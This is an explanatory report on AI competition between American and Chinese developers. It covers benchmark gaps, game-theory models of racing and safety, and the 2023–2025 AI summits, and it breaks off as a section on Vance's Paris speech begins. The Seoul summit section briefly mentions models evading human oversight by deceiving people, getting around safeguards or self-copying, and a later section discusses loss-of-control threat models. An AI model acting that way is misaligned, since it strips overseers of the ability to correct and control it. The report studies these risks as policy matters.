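# Competition among AI developers and between the United States and China: its effect on summits, safety commitments and regulation

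## Who is competing, and how governments affect the pace

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. The US and Chinese governments are also competing for the economic and military advantage that such models may bring. The leading companies train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Training and running a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

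The rivalry affects safety because tests and safeguards take time and money. American frontier developers each publish a safety framework, a set of rules that links dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to the safeguards the company promises to have in place. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to rush the tests or loosen the rules, and a government that fears losing its lead has a reason not to legislate. Executives and officials often cite the race as the reason for a decision, but showing that it was the cause requires evidence in each case.

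### The developers

Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta fund this largely from advertising profits. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they depend on sales of their models and very large investments, including from Microsoft in OpenAI and from Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Google therefore competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), put private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable American models to China's 30.

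At least six Chinese companies train large AI models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists recent flagship releases from Tencent (Hy4), DeepSeek (V4 Pro), Moonshot AI (Kimi K3.1 Pro), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM 5.3), and Alibaba. The sixth is ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on profits from games, online shopping and advertising. The other three are younger and have fewer financial resources. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has since raised billions, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. After the success of its Kimi K3 model in July, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a report cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*.

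### Current scores, and how far China trails

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which success on harder tests counts for more. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is set at 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

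Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain represents about four months of progress. Despite their high scores, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch sets for its staff when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried them on tasks from Epoch's own office.

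The best reading of the evidence up to December 2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to seven months. Analysts measure this lag by counting the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first American model to reach the same score. Using this method, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

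On Epoch's scores, how far Chinese models trail American ones also depends heavily on which Chinese model is compared. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking came out on 25 July 2025 and scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 on 31 March and OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.1 on 16 April, which puts the Alibaba model between three and four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months later. Epoch's interval for DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147, a range equal to about five months of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

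The estimated lag also depends on which American score a Chinese score is matched with. American records rise in jumps, so a Chinese score nearly always falls between two of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst who writes as scaling01 notes that matching it with the earlier record overstates the lag, while matching it with the later one understates it. The analyst prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's scores and compare the curves.

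Most of the remaining disagreement arises because people compare different things. Many estimates of China's position are based on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest of these are now Chinese, while the leading American models are closed. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that lag, and an average gap of eight points, for January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The two figures can diverge because a big American release widens the gap in points immediately, whereas the lag in months grows only with the time that passes without a comparable Chinese release. Epoch also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the true gap is larger. The true gap could also be smaller,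 because a comparison of open models would miss the more powerful version of Alibaba's latest flagship, which the company has kept closed.

The choice of benchmark matters even more, as the reception of Kimi K3 showed. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, and it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios based the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought the gap could shrink to weeks. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, estimated the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes then tested the model on hacking tasks, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber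 Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. Mowshowitz adds that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden leap.

Other official tests give estimates similar to Epoch's. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested only cyber skills and found open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the newest and lowest figure, 93 days,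 but uses a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scores 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on a scale kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Some publications give the performance gap as a percentage instead. Stanford's AI Index found 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because scores near the top of a test bunch together and a small difference can take a long time to close.

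All of these estimates leave out models that a company has built but not released. One online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, illustrates the size of the effect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which suggests a gap of about two months. But Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Counting unreleased models, the gap was about six months. Outsiders can't calculate this gap accurately, and it could change sharply if a Chinese company began to hold back its best models.

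The order among the American companies is also unsettled. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of specialist work but found it weak at software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the same model second. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had found the same split in the model's predecessor. A claim that a company or country "leads" in AI usually needs to specify the kind of work.

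### Two races

Companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Their closest rivals are often in the same country. Fable 5.2, for example, broke a record held by OpenAI, and OpenAI matched the new record within the month. Chinese developers also compete, partly on price. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text comparison and cost 40% less.

States compete for economic and military advantage. President Trump was describing this contest when he said, in a remark Thorbecke quotes, that "whoever wins AI, wins". Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* makes a more careful case, putting the American lead at about seven months and arguing that even a short lead gives the government and American companies time to strengthen their defences before dangerous capabilities spread. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)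 described the United States and China as racing to build more powerful models while voicing worries about them. People disagree about whether China is racing towards the same goal as the United States.

People easily confuse competition among American AI companies with competition between the United States and China, because the same companies take part in both and a company that wants lighter rules has an incentive to present its own interest as the nation's. But slowing down affects the two differently. If Anthropic held back a model for three months and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers, but the American lead over China would hardly change because OpenAI's model would still be available. A law that delayed every American developer by three months would not put any of them behind another, but it could shrink the national lead by as much as the delay. Competition with China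 is therefore a poor reason for one American company to drop a safeguard that its American rivals keep. It is a better, though still contestable, reason to oppose a rule that binds all American developers and none in China. The 2026 proposals to slow development had to address both kinds of competition.

A company's interests can also conflict with its government's. Nvidia, the American firm that makes most of the leading AI chips, earns money by selling chips in China, but those chips help Chinese developers catch up.

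### How governments change the pace

Governments mostly affect the speed of AI development indirectly, through the things developers need: chips, electricity, sites, customers, permission and money. Government action on any of these can speed up development or slow it down.

Governments affect the gap between the United States and China most directly through chip supply. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." It is less clear how much of China's lag the controls explain, because other factors also affect it. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes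 how Chinese developers have become more efficient and, according to US agencies, have trained on the outputs of American models.

Data centres need land, power and permits, and one level of government may help computing capacity grow while another restricts it. *SpaceX's FCC approval clears AI computing for orbit* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, cleared SpaceX to fly up to a million solar-powered computing satellites by 2040. In the same month, American voters passed about 38 of 44 ballot measures limiting data centres. *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026) cites a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned American capacity. If anything like that share is delayed for long, local planning votes will have slowed American AI more than most laws written to slow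 it.

Governments can influence AI developers through what they buy (procurement). In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts are small compared with private investment, but a government can attach conditions to its purchases or switch to another supplier.

Law can be the fastest way for governments to affect the pace. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that American export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for a time in 2026, and that it returned with stricter filters on coding and cybersecurity requests. Export controls that came from competition between states had interrupted the business of a leading American company.

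Chip subsidies affect the pace of AI development slowly. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to build up its domestic chip industry. Factories take years to build and longer to run well, so such subsidies do little for the following year's models but may matter a good deal for those of the 2030s.

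## What game theory says about races and safety

Executives and officials who cite the race usually argue that they can't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that argument holds. It also suggests what evidence to look for in a particular case, such as how large the lead is, how much the rivals mind losing and what they know about each other.

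### A race between two teams

Many later models build on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

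A team that wins with a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety below s − D. Its expected payoff from overtaking is then just under s − D, while its expected payoff from staying behind is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

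s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is its chance of success. But any level above D/e gives the follower a reason to overtake, so the leader chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity of 0.5, that limit rises to 0.4. The follower could then win with safety just under 0.2, but it can also expect a payoff of 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by overtaking. At enmity of 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. Halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, but policy arguments mostly concern the lead, on the grounds that a larger one leaves more time for safety.

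### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. They then compare three situations, with n teams:

- If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses safety of μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c/(en − e + 1).
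- If all capabilities are public, the top team chooses D/e, where D is its lead over the second team.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. For μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
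| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams nearly always makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take big risks, and they seldom win when there are many competitors.

Surprisingly, giving teams information about capabilities makes disaster more likely in this model. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it would. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', but making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows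 only its own.

Real AI developers are somewhere in between, since benchmarks cover their released models but not the ones they keep internal.

### Luck and catching up

In the original model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, using a quantity called decisiveness for how reliably a better score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 77% at 6. As decisiveness grows without limit, the better score always wins and the leader's safety returns to D/e.

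More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also changes the result about information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6.

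Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built rapidly in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The example shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, but it doesn't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate it.

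A race can be more dangerous when one competitor is behind than when the two are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states learn about the technology's risks over time. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands the risks better. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that is only moderately hostile waits. The danger comes from a very hostile state that is behind but still capable enough to win by cutting corners on safety. If that state catches up, the risk falls. This complicates the case for holding a rival back, because a larger lead could make the rival either give up or act more recklessly.

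Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the total risk. Making a risky technology somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have waited or chosen a milder version. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who copy whichever approach does best. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. In a short race, where the final prize outweighs anything earned along the way, developers as a group do better if everyone is safe when p is above 1 − 1/v. Without regulation, safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer who faces a safe one takes the whole prize instead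 of sharing it.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, safety rules only delay the benefits, and above 78%, developers are careful anyway. In a long race, safe developers often win without regulation, because steady earnings matter more than the final prize.

The lower threshold is not a sensible guide to how much risk a society should accept, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. If a disaster would also harm people outside the race, rules become worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

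*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why an executive might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds every firm removes pressure that no firm can escape alone.

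In their model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can improve safety, because they can invest in both safety and performance. Limiting the computing power available to a small group of leading developers could therefore slow them down but also make their models more dangerous.

There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play in pairs, repeatedly choosing between a safe move and an unsafe one that was 1.5 times as fast. Neither raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one.

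The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings come from analyses that the researchers ran after the data failed to support their original hypotheses. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models playing the same game followed more extreme strategies than people did.

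### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether talks can help depends largely on whether each side would rather race alone while the other holds back or have both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race alone. In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives example payoffs for an assurance game between two states. Changing a single number turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

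| Outcome for one state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A promise to hold back is worth little unless breaking it brings a penalty or the states will face each other often enough for retaliation to matter. In the assurance game, a state should hold back if it believes the other is likely enough to do the same. With these numbers, any chance above one in nine is enough. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to exceed one half. Talks, inspections and public commitments can raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back, without changing what either side wants.

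Some AI executives describe their position as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin*. Such statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, because a company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer that nobody has accepted.

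In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two competing companies and show that the game they are in depends on the risk of disaster. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities move ahead of it. Each company earns more as its own capabilities grow and less as its rival's grow. If the risk is low, both companies do better by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so they have no reason to agree on restraint, even if the public would want it. At intermediate risk, both would do better if they both went slowly, but racing is also stable, as in an assurance game. If the risk is high enough, a company gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

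A company can lose little by slowing down first. In one of their intermediate examples, a company that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That loss of about 1.5% is still enough to keep a company that cares only about profit in the race.

Information plays a different role in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis than in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the precipice*, where teams choose their safety level once and so can use what they learn about a rival only to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to each other over time, but a company that can develop a better model in secret for long enough can break an agreement and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, restraint can therefore last only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest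 that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer, could shorten that delay.

Openness alone may not be enough, however. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that cannot resume once they stop. If each thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, detecting a stop faster can make matters worse at first, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

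### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that states racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all thinking tasks, are in an assurance game. They accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that these lead to the opposite conclusion. Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that rational governments know this.

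If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country. A state would have to survive all three dangers to benefit from winning the race, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer that neither builds the system.

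The main objection is that a shared danger may not deter anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument formally. If a disaster would hit both states whoever caused it, and the other state is going to build the system anyway, holding back doesn't avoid the disaster. The loss is the same whether a state builds or holds back, so it doesn't affect the decision, however large it is.

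Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as just as catastrophic as losing control of its own, it will build one.

The disagreement is therefore about whether one state's restraint makes the other's more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could make restraint mutual, because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres and would look different from civilian AI. That is the weakest part of their case. They concede that more efficient training methods, or training spread across many sites, would make such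 a project harder to identify. The leading developers are also commercial companies whose most advanced models are often their next products, so it is hard to say where civilian AI ends.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would wait for an agreement. They expect any great power that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to disable the rival's project, and this could include attacking its data centres. The great power would do so because it would face disaster whether the rival lost control of the system or used it as a weapon. If both sides expect this, neither can gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

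A credible threat of sabotage reduces the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff, 12 in the table above, falls below 10, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and talks are more likely to succeed.

The main objection is that the threat could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might launch a limited attack, gambling that the war would stay limited. A state that expected its rival to harden or hide its data centres would have a reason to strike early. Deterrence also requires each side to know how far along the other is, which is difficult when the most capable models are secret.

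### Where the models depart from reality

Nearly all of these models assume that safety work slows development. It often does, but customers also want reliable products, and some developers hope to start a race to the top in which companies copy each other's good practice. If safer AI systems sell better, competition could increase spending on some kinds of safety. It would do less for precautions against rare disasters, because customers never see those precautions.

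Even when safety does slow development, nobody has measured how much speed is lost for a given gain in safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when countries would choose a moratorium, and it assumes a value of 0.85 for the safety of a racing country. The models are more useful for showing what raises or lowers the danger of a race than for estimating the chance of disaster.

Many of these models also assume a single winner. So far the AI race has had no finish line, and American companies have taken the lead from each other within weeks. A company that loses the lead can regain it with its next model, which should reduce the temptation to risk everything on one release. The single-winner models fit better if some future system would give its owner a permanent lead. Fudenberg and Koh avoid the assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by letting both companies earn profits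 throughout the race, and they still find conditions in which racing is stable.

Finally, the models treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. But people within a company disagree about risk. In 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI and other leading developers over concerns that release schedules were taking priority over safety. Countries are even less like single players. The United States contains several rival developers, a chip maker that wants to sell to China, and government agencies with different aims. A president could prefer mutual restraint with China and still be unable to stop American companies from racing each other.

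## The summits from Bletchley Park to Paris, 2023–2025

International summits give rival governments a chance to find out whether their rivals would also hold back. American and Chinese officials attended three summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2025, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul and in Paris. At Bletchley Park, both countries signed a warning that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris, China signed a statement that did not include such a warning, and the United States did not sign it.

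France had moved the Paris summit's agenda away from catastrophic risk by the summer of 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election and before the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. The change therefore came months before Vice President JD Vance used the summit to dismiss worries about safety and to warn other countries against Chinese technology. Competition shaped the new agenda mostly through Europe's wish to catch up with both the United States and China, rather than through American rivalry with China.

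| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Main aims | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Wider access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and trust |
| Governments that signed | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
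| United States | Signed | Signed both texts | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Attended but signed neither text | Signed |
| Severe risks from frontier models | Catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | No mention |
| Company promises | Cooperation with governments on safety tests | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | No new set, but four more companies joined the Seoul commitments |

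### Bletchley Park: a shared warning

The British government convened the first summit to agree on next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participating governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They feared that people might misuse a model, or that its developers might fail to make it act as intended and lose control of it. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

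In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to study AI risks together and to develop policies in response, but each remained free to choose its own approach. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or limits on AI development. The signatories also agreed to consider the merits of "pro-innovation" regulation, so even the summit text most focused on safety, of the three, included economic aims.

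China signed the summit's general warning but did not support a separate document on testing. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records an understanding that governments and developers should work together on testing new models. Ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI supported it, but no Chinese company did. The United States and its partners went ahead with the practical work on unreleased models without China.

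Britain also used the summit to create lasting institutions. Ministers told Parliament that they had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and commissioned a scientific report on the risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern AI research, led the report.

### Seoul: a plan for thresholds

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit together and widened its agenda to safety, innovation and inclusivity (sharing the benefits of AI more evenly). Leaders signed a short declaration and ministers signed a more detailed statement. Both texts appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024).

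The ministers' statement is the most specific of the summit texts on severe risks. The ministers recognised that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

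Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, notes that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and discussed safety, but it does not explain why China did not sign.

### How the Seoul commitments work

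The summit's most concrete result came from companies. Sixteen of them, from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to follow these steps:

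1. **Set thresholds.** The company decides what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it chose that level and gives examples.
2. **Assess the model.** It checks how close the model is to a threshold before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
3. **Add safeguards.** It reduces the risk, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting the model's trained parameters from theft.
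4. **Decide whether to continue.** It carries on only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets a threshold for models that can give people without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its testers find that a new model meets it. The company could still release the model if its filters reliably blocked dangerous requests. If users could easily get around the filters, the company would have to improve them or hold the model back. If the company couldn't prevent the model from being stolen, it might even have to stop developing it.

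The commitments make no exception for competition, so a company that released a model above its threshold could not excuse itself by pointing to a less careful rival. Such a promise could be valuable in an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. The signatories included all five American frontier developers listed earlier, so each had some reason to expect restraint from its closest competitors.

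But a company under pressure to release a risky model could raise its threshold instead of breaking the promise. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models, with advice from governments and outside experts where it considers that appropriate. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly, and no regulator had the power to punish it for raising a threshold. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Bengio welcomed the commitments but said governments would have to support them with regulation.

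Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the original signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called AI safety a "crucial responsibility". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not sign. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). None of the three Chinese signatories is among the companies with published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled in early 2025 by the AI testing organisation METR.

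### Paris: from safety to action

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron had put Anne Bouverot, a former telecommunications executive with a doctorate in AI, in charge of preparing it. Safety became one of five themes, alongside AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and international governance. The agenda did not include the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, which had been a central concern at Bletchley Park.

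The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its priorities include narrowing the digital divide, avoiding market concentration and limiting AI's environmental impact. The signatories also welcomed an observatory for AI's energy use and announced a platform to help more countries build AI for public purposes.

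On safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits but only noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on "information integrity", the reliability of the information people receive. The statement doesn't mention weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

France also used the summit to attract investors. It announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Macron compared the sum with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced three weeks earlier. He also promoted France's nuclear electricity to companies looking for sites, answering Trump's oil and gas slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with "plug, baby,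 plug", according to the Associated Press article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. She told the Paris summit that AI "has to be safe" but also promised to "cut red tape", according to the Lincoln Daily News's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*.

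### Vance's speech

Vance opened by telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows that he made separate arguments about regulation and about China.

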